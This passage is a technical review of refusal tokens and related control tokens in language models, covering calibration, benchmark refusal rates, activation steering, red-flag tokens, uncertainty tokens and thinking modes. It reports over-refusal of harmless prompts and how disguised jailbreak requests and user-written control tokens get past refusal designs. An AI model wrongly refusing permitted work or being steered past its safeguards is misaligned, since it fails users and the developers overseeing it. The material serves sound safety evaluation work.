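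$$T = \frac{\text{cost of a wrong refusal}}{\text{cost of a wrong refusal} + \text{cost of a wrong answer}}.$$

This works only if the model is calibrated. For example, about a fifth of the questions to which it assigns a refusal probability of 0.2 should actually call for a refusal. Calibration error is calculated by grouping predictions with similar probabilities, comparing each group's average probability with the actual frequency of questions that call for a refusal, and averaging the differences.

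Jain and colleagues measured this error with the original probabilities and again after temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant fitted on a separate set of examples. With a constant of 2, the cat question's probability would rise from 0.20 to 0.33, and a threshold of 0.25 would produce a refusal. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which of two questions has the higher probability of a refusal, so a different value of $T$ can still produce any division of the questions that was possible before scaling. Better calibration therefore makes the threshold easier to choose but doesn't make the model better at telling the questions apart.

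### Refusal tokens on unfamiliar questions

CoCoNot supplied both the training data and the test, so the scores describe questions of a familiar kind. Alagharu and colleagues later ran the fine-tuned model with category tokens on several other collections. They compared it with Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat version of the same base model, and with a version whose internal activity they adjusted while it wrote. Llama 3.3, a much larger model, judged the responses. The table gives the share of questions refused:

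| Questions | Category tokens | Category tokens with internal adjustment | Meta's chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| To answer: CoCoNot contrast data | 11.9% | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| To answer: XSTest | 28.0% | 3.6% | 8.4% |
| To answer: OR-Bench Hard | 23.9% | 5.8% | 60.6% |
| To answer: all five collections | 17.1% | 3.4% | 29.4% |
| To refuse: CoCoNot | 94.0% | 96.1% | 26.5% |
| To refuse: WildJailbreak, disguised requests | 20.5% | 44.6% | 77.4% |
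| To refuse: all nine collections | 65.2% | 79.4% | 66.8% |

The two CoCoNot figures for the token model give an F1 score of about 0.947, close to the 0.946 that Jain and colleagues reported, even though the judge was different.

Results on other benchmarks are less consistent. The token model wrongly refused more than twice as many questions on XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, as it did among CoCoNot's own contrast questions. It had learned to recognize CoCoNot's contrast questions better than other questions that only resemble ones it should refuse. The ranking was reversed on OR-Bench Hard, another set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, where Meta's version made far more wrong refusals.

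The token model's weakest result was on disguised harmful requests. It refused about a fifth of them, while Meta's version refused more than three quarters. The gap shows how much the method depends on recognising harmful requests, but not that refusal tokens make a model easier to deceive, because the two models went through different training. When the model doesn't recognise a request as harmful, it gives the refuse token a low probability, and a threshold low enough to trigger a refusal would also make it refuse many harmless requests.

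The averages over all collections count every question equally, so large collections affect them most. OR-Bench Hard alone accounts for much of Meta's 29.4%. If each of the five collections had the same weight, Meta's version would wrongly refuse 19.2% of questions on average and the token model 15.6%, a much smaller difference.

### The categories inside the model

The adjusted version in the table came from a study of how fine-tuning with category tokens changes the network internally. Alagharu and colleagues found a distinct direction for each of the five categories in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question. A direction is a pattern across many of these numbers, and it can be stronger or weaker for a given question. Adjusting these patterns during generation increased refusals of harmful requests by 14.2 percentage points and reduced wrong refusals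 by 13.7. Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning were almost unchanged.

The adjustment doesn't isolate the value of the categories, because part of the improvement may come from a small classifier trained on the model's activations. The classifier first decides whether a question calls for a refusal, which determines whether the adjustment favours refusing or answering. The main results also count all refusals together, so they don't show whether the direction for incomplete requests affects only those requests.

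Alagharu and colleagues conclude that training with refusal tokens created the directions, because they found almost no similarity to directions computed the same way from the base model. The five similarities ranged from −0.01 to 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means none in common. A weakness of this comparison is that they measured activations at the matching category token, which they had put at the end of each prompt. The base model had never learned what these tokens mean, so its activations there could hardly have resembled those of the trained model. The separation between categories may also partly reflect the different tokens at the ends of the prompts.

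A comparison with a model that learned to refuse without special tokens would be more informative. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied eleven kinds of refusal in three such models and also found different directions for different kinds, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. So a model can have distinct internal directions without category tokens, although the tokens may make them more distinct.

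However, Joad and colleagues found that strengthening any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused, with correct and wrong refusals rising together. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse. One led to refusals that cited a policy, and another led to requests for missing information. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, a small study of Gemma models, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) similarly changed the vocabulary of refusals while the model kept refusing.

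If this also holds for models with category tokens, adjusting a category's internal direction would be a poor way to change only that category's refusal rate. Jain and colleagues instead apply thresholds to the model's prediction for each question, without changing its activations, so a threshold for incomplete requests affects only questions that the model has put into that category.

### Flagging harm in the middle of a response

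A refuse token commits the model before it writes the response, so it cannot help when a response starts harmlessly and becomes harmful later. To address this, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce a warning token at any point where their own text is harmful or about to become so, in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*.

The red flag doesn't introduce a refusal. In training, it appears at a random position inside a harmful response, more often near the beginning than near the end, and the response continues after it. The loss has three parts:

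- The first raises the probability of the flag at the chosen position and at the positions before it.
- The second keeps the predictions after the flag close to those of the original model.
- The third does the same for ordinary conversations, in which no flag appears.

This requires a much smaller change than refusal training, because the model only has to insert one token rather than replace one kind of response with another. The company that runs the model can watch for the token and withhold the text before the user sees it. This protection works only while the company controls the output, because people who run the model on their own computers can ignore the token and read the text.

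Xhonneux and colleagues considered the same two controls as for refusal tokens, a logit bias and a threshold, and chose the threshold because it was simpler to apply. They set it to 0.001 for two models and 0.01 for a third. These thresholds are so low because the flag shares probability with the whole vocabulary at every position, while the refuse token has only one likely alternative at a single position. A flag with a probability of 0.001 would almost never appear in the text, but a program that reads the probabilities can still detect it.

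Xhonneux and colleagues also tested a version with the flag always at the start of the response, adapted from the work of Jain and colleagues. Unlike a refuse token, this flag is followed by harmful text. They argue that Jain and colleagues' original design would resist attacks about as well as ordinary safety training, because its refuse token appears only before refusals. If an attack leads the model to answer a harmful request, the response will have started with a respond token, and nothing later would mark it as harmful.

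The movable flag also worked in multi-turn conversations, although the training data contained only single exchanges. When the researchers put harmful questions after several harmless turns, the flag's probability stayed low during the harmless turns and rose sharply when the content became harmful.

### Tokens for "I don't know"

The same technique can teach a model to decline when it lacks knowledge. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added an uncertainty token to a model's vocabulary and continued training on ordinary text. Where the model is uncertain about the next token, the modified training objective shifts some probability to the new token. If the model would have wrongly completed a sentence with "Germany", it should produce the uncertainty token instead. Nobody has to label any questions, because the model's errors in predicting the text show what it doesn't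 know. But the model makes this decision at every token, whereas with the refuse token it makes one judgement about the whole question.

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) returns to whole questions and examines where to place the token. It first estimated what the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 already knew. The model answered each training question five times, with different solved examples in the prompt, and a larger model checked the answers. If all five were wrong, the study added an "I don't know" token to the training response. Questions the model answered correctly more often also counted more in the loss, up to six times as much as those it never got right.

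In the main version, the token follows the correct answer, so the model first gives an answer and then casts doubt on it. In a second version the token comes first, as a refuse token does. The study found the later position better and explains this by timing: the model can take its own answer into account before it expresses any doubt. The published figures support a simpler reading. The share of wrong answers marked with the first version follows from its accuracy and precision, which gives this comparison:

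| Questions | Position of the token | Correct answers marked | Wrong answers marked | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general) | before the answer | 26.8% | 77% | 1.36 |
| HaluEval (general) | after the answer | 11.4% | 56% | 1.36 |
| MedQA (medicine) | before the answer | 45.2% | 76% | 0.82 |
| MedQA (medicine) | after the answer | 21.6% | 51% | 0.81 |
| SciQ (science) | before the answer | 15.6% | 50% | 1.02 |
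| SciQ (science) | after the answer | 3.7% | 22% | 1.02 |

Placed after the answer, the token casts doubt on fewer correct answers, but it also misses many more wrong ones. The last column is a measure from signal detection theory,

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{wrong answers marked}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{correct answers marked}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It estimates how well a model separates two groups, however cautious its cut-off is, and a value of 0 means no better than chance. The calculation assumes that the model's doubt follows bell curves of equal width for correct and wrong answers. On that assumption, the two positions separate right from wrong equally well on all three sets. The model with the token in front is simply quicker to express doubt, and a higher threshold might have given it the same results as the other version.

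The careful estimate of knowledge mattered more. R-Tuning, an earlier method that sorts training questions only into known and unknown, reaches a $d'$ of 1.25, 0.58 and 0.77 on the three sets when it uses the same token after the answer.

A third version, the closest to a refusal, replaced the whole answer with the token. Accuracy on the medical questions fell to 7.5%, compared with 18.5% when the token followed an answer. Some of that drop comes from the scoring, because a response without an answer can't be correct. But the token also replaced answers that would have been correct, and a user who sees only the token can't recover them.

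## What refusal tokens share with the earlier methods, and what is different

Let $x$ be the prompt, $c$ the label and $y$ the response that follows it. By the chain rule, a model writes a particular label and then a particular response with probability $p(c \mid x)\,p(y \mid c, x)$. Adding this up over all the labels gives the probability of the response:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid c, x).$$

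The first factor, $p(c \mid x)$, is an estimate of which kind of text belongs here, and the second describes how each kind of text reads. All the methods depend on the second factor, and models trained with CTRL's domain codes, SteerLM's attribute labels or web addresses in front of documents learn only that one. Someone outside the model chooses the label, which replaces the first factor with 1 for that label and 0 for the others. A model with refusal tokens learns both factors, so it can choose a label itself, and a developer can use $p(c \mid x)$ as a score and overrule the choice.

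An ordinary chat model also has some probability of refusing, but that probability is spread over the many words that might open a refusal, such as "Sorry", "I can't" or "Unfortunately". The refuse token collects it into one number before the response begins.

### Chosen tokens and forced tokens

In the example of the neighbour's cat, the refuse token had a probability of 0.2. Jain and colleagues found that 97% of responses were refusals after a refuse token and 14% after a respond token. If these rates apply to the cat question and the program samples the token, the overall chance of a refusal is

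$$0.2 \times 0.97 + 0.8 \times 0.14 \approx 0.31.$$

This chance of refusal is 50% higher than the refusal token's own probability, and more than a third of the refusals come after a respond token. With a threshold, the chance of refusal is 0.97 if the refusal token's probability is above the threshold and 0.14 if it is below.

But the two rates come from responses for which the model chose the token, and they need not hold when a program forces it. Suppose that half of all questions are suspicious and half are harmless. The model gives the respond token a probability of 0.1 on the suspicious ones and 0.9 on the harmless ones. After a respond token, it still refuses 60% of the suspicious questions and 9% of the harmless ones. Among responses where the model chose the respond token, the refusal rate is

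$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.60 + 0.9 \times 0.09}{0.1 + 0.9} \approx 0.14,$$

because nearly all of these questions are harmless. If a program forces the respond token on every question, the rate is the plain average of 60% and 9%, or about 35%. The model hasn't changed, only the mix of questions that get the token. For the cat question, a threshold of 0.5 produces the respond token, which the model favoured anyway, so 14% is a reasonable guess. A threshold of 0.1 forces the refuse token against odds of four to one, and the 97% is less certain.

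The rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. Many of the 29 answers that followed a refuse token opened with a disclaimer. When asked for its personal opinion on climate change, the model wrote that it had none and then described the scientific consensus. The judge counted this as an answer. Jain and colleagues checked 150 of the judge's verdicts on a model without the tokens and found 13 errors. Twelve were qualified answers like this one that should have counted as refusals, so both the 97% and the 14% are probably a little too low.

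### Did control codes already provide a score?

Jain and colleagues state that control codes, unlike refusal tokens, give no probability that a refusal is needed and no way to calibrate refusals without retraining. CTRL's source attribution uses Bayes' rule to score a finished text under every code, but the decision to refuse has to come before the response exists. Keskar and colleagues could have scored a prompt alone, but that would have ranked the likely sources of the question rather than predicting what kind of response it needs.

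The attribution score is also unlikely to be calibrated, because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so small errors compound. Suppose the model mistakenly gives each token 5% more probability under one code than under another. After 100 tokens, the first code is ahead by a factor of $1.05^{100}$, or about 130 to 1. The refuse token's probability, by contrast, is a single prediction that training adjusts directly.

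Some earlier models also predicted quality labels before the text those labels describe. The models of Korbak and colleagues learned to predict "good" or "bad" before each sentence, and Maini and colleagues used the predicted probability of their tag to discard risky continuations. Metadata placed after a document also trains a model to predict a label, but only from text that is already there. Refusal tokens add one prediction per question, made before the response, with a threshold that the developer can adjust.

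Jain and colleagues tested the calibration of that prediction by comparing the predicted refusal rate with how often the model actually refused, and found an average error of 0.27. The common formula accounts for some of this. With the rates above, a token probability of $p$ leads to a refusal rate of $0.14 + 0.83p$, which ranges from 14% to 97%. This differs from $p$ by at most 0.14, so it explains about half the error at best. When they rescaled the probabilities to the range of refusal rates that the model covers, the error fell to 0.13, and temperature scaling reduced it to 0.08. Even perfect calibration would only mean that the score predicts how often the model refuses, and a developer also needs to know how often it should refuse at a given score.

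### Thinking modes that the user sets

Jain and colleagues suggest that tokens for thinking follow the same pattern as refusal tokens. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, often in thousands of tokens. This helps with hard problems but wastes time and money on easy ones, so developers have trained models that can respond with or without written working.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, learned thinking and non-thinking modes in one round of fine-tuning. Half of the design is an ordinary control token, a flag in the user's message or the system prompt that requests thinking or no thinking. Responses in both modes contain a block for reasoning, which is empty in non-thinking mode. Some thinking examples carry no flag, which makes thinking the default. The developers also put several flags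 in long conversations and trained the model to obey the last one.

The empty block is also a label. Qwen3 writes it after a no-thinking flag, which only comes from outside the model. A developer can also force the block by having a program write it at the start of the response, which is how Qwen3's official switch works, according to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026).

The mode matters most for hard mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for American school students, the largest Qwen3 model scored 85.7% with thinking and 40.1% without. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, the scores were 98.0% and 91.2%. On Arena Hard, the model did slightly better without thinking, scoring 96.1 against 95.6 with it.

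OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a label with three levels, such as "Reasoning: low", that goes in the system prompt and sets how much the model reasons. The larger model scored 50.4% on the 2025 AIME at the low level, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, its scores ranged only from 85.9% to 90.0%. More reasoning didn't always help. On the harder part of a health benchmark, the smaller model scored 9.0 at low, 12.9 at medium and 10.8 at high.

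The reasoning level influences how much the model reasons but doesn't fix the length. On questions that test for social bias, *BiasTrace* (2026) measured an average of 24 tokens of reasoning at the low level and 86 at medium, and at least half of the responses at the low level had no reasoning. On AIME problems, the smaller gpt-oss model averaged more than 20,000 tokens.

Newer commercial models offer similar settings for effort. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests models on the kind of data work that companies do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3 at low effort, 45.1 at medium, 47.6 at high and 51.8 at extra-high. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash peaked at medium, scoring 18.3, 26.9 and 26.2 at its three levels. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash treat "medium" as "high", so choosing "medium" on those models has no separate effect.

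A setting in a commercial service also doesn't have to be a control token, because software can cut the thinking off instead. Qwen3's developers do this by inserting a sentence saying that time is short and the answer must follow. The model could answer from unfinished reasoning even though they hadn't trained it to. But limiting thinking can lower performance. In *Sanzaru* (2026), where teams of models have to defuse a simulated bomb, Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of games without thinking, 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap.

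### When the thinking label and the text disagree

In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how far switching off a model's thinking stops it from reasoning. They gave six models questions with thinking off or at its lowest setting, and used another model to look for explicit reasoning in the visible text. It found some in 5% of responses to yes-or-no questions, 46% of those to multiple-choice questions and 99.7% of those to open-ended mathematics questions.

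The last figure is weak evidence of poor adherence. Qwen3's no-thinking training data included mathematics, where a good answer shows its steps, so the label still selects worked solutions even though the switch removes the separate block of working. A stricter test added an instruction to answer directly without any reasoning. Visible reasoning still appeared in 62% of the open-ended responses, and accuracy fell by about 15 points in the models whose thinking was fully off. When Lei and colleagues started the response with "The answer is" in four of the models, accuracy on these questions dropped from 84% to 33%.

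Conflicting labels can themselves hurt performance. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) forced an empty thought on models whose prompts still requested thinking. On questions about images and video, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and a related model lost between 2.0 and 6.4 points of accuracy compared with switching thinking off. Neither condition contained any thinking, so the conflict between the request and the empty thought probably caused the drop. The same could happen with a forced refusal token.

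Models also have to predict where the thinking ends. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion parameters sometimes never wrote the closing marker and kept reasoning until they reached the token limit. Mellum2's developers had to force the thinking to end after 32,000 tokens.

### Thinkless: a mode that the model picks

*Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to choose for itself between a think token and a short token. It writes the probability of the model's output as $p(c \mid x)\,p(y \mid c, x)$, the same two factors as for refusal tokens, and trains the model on them in two stages.

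The first stage of Thinkless is conditional training. A reasoning model wrote a long solution to each problem, a second model wrote a short one, and each solution was paired with its token, so the model practices following both tokens on every problem. A refusal-token model sees each training question with only one of its tokens. Forcing a token should therefore work better in Thinkless, and the results after this stage fit that. In one version, with the control tokens inserted by hand, answers on the 2024 AIME averaged 18,880 tokens with 29% accuracy after the think token, and 3,023 tokens with 7% accuracy after the short token. Similar pairs might make refusal tokens easier to force on borderline questions, but developers would hardly want to write compliant responses to dangerous requests.

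The second stage uses reinforcement learning to teach the choice. A correct short answer earns 1, a correct long one earns $1 - \gamma$ (with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1), and any wrong answer earns −1. If short answers to a problem are right with probability $a_s$ and long ones with probability $a_t$, the average rewards are $2a_s - 1$ and $(2 - \gamma)a_t - 1$. Thinking pays when

$$a_s < \left(1 - \frac{\gamma}{2}\right) a_t.$$

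At $\gamma = 0.5$, the model should think only if short answers are less than three quarters as accurate as long ones. The developer sets this trade-off during training, but can change a refusal threshold afterwards. The think token also has a probability, though, which rose fairly smoothly with problem difficulty on MATH-500, so a developer could put a threshold on it in the same way.

Standard reinforcement learning failed here because it averages the training signal over all the tokens in a response. The first token of a 200-token answer therefore counts 25 times as much as the first token of a 5,000-token answer. Within 120 updates, the model had almost stopped thinking. Fang and colleagues fixed this by giving the control token a separate, constant weight.

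| Test | Share of problems with thinking | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, Thinkless | Tokens, original model | Tokens, Thinkless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 13% | 83.5% | 84.2% | 1,919 | 624 |
| Minerva Algebra | 26% | 95.8% | 94.6% | 3,029 | 1,144 |
| MATH-500 | 52% | 86.1% | 81.8% | 5,675 | 2,555 |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 28.0% | 27.3% | 18,063 | 7,099 |

Thinkless reserved its thinking mode for the harder tests and scored about four points lower on MATH-500 than the original model, which always thinks. But not all of the saving in tokens came from choosing when to think. On the AIME, Thinkless used thinking mode for every problem and still used 61% fewer tokens, because reinforcement learning had also shortened its long answers. Fang and colleagues tested only mathematics, where a program can supply the reward by checking each answer. Few requests that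 call for a refusal can be checked this way.

A prompt can also have a model choose the effort level. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) shows a model a task and has it name the lowest effort level it predicts will be enough. *HRBench* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs gpt-oss to adjust its effort level to the problem.

### The methods side by side

The table compares the main methods on the four design choices from the beginning:

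| Method | What the label records | Who assigns it in training | Does the model learn to predict it? | Who sets it at use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL's domain codes | source of the text | it comes with the text | no | user |
| "Good" and "bad" labels | score of each sentence | an automatic scorer | yes, from the text so far | developer |
| SteerLM | ratings of the response | a model trained on human ratings | no | user or developer |
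| Web address before the text | source of the page | it comes with the page | no | user, if anyone |
| Metadata after the text | source, quality or topic | the page or a classifier | yes, from the finished text | nobody |
| Refusal tokens | kind of response | the makers of the dataset | yes, from the question | model, within the developer's threshold |
| Qwen3's thinking flag | whether working follows | the developers, who know how they made each response | only the empty block after it | user or developer |
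| gpt-oss reasoning level | amount of reasoning | OpenAI | no need, as the prompt supplies it | whoever writes the system prompt |
| Thinkless | long or short solution | the researchers, who know which model wrote it | yes, from the question | model |

Label errors are less of a problem when the label records a known fact, such as a web page's address or whether a response includes reasoning steps. Quality and refusal labels require judgement, and two judges can easily disagree, as with the qualified answers about climate change.

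### Who may set a token

A label's position affects who can change it. Qwen3 follows the last flag in the conversation, and users can put flags in their messages, so a user can reverse an earlier setting. The gpt-oss level belongs in the system prompt, and OpenAI trains these models to prioritize system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. A refusal threshold is set in the program that reads the probabilities, not in the text, so users can affect the outcome only through $p(c \mid x)$, by how they word the question. Whoever writes a control token steers the response, so a company that relies on one for safety has to prevent users from writing it, as Jain and colleagues advise for the respond token.

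Developers can also break the link between token and behaviour by accident. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3 models to assign diagnosis codes to descriptions of tumours. Afterwards, the models no longer did any thinking before answering these questions, even in thinking mode. This is probably because the fine-tuning examples contained only direct answers, so the thinking-mode label no longer helped the models predict the text.

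Refusal tokens could lose their effect in the same way if a company fine-tuned the model on its own conversations and nearly all of them contained answers rather than refusals. Jain and colleagues ran their main tests straight after supervised fine-tuning, so the 97% and 14% rates are for a model with no further training. The company could guard against this loss by mixing some of the original refusals, answers and contrast data into later training, then measure the two rates again to check whether it had worked.
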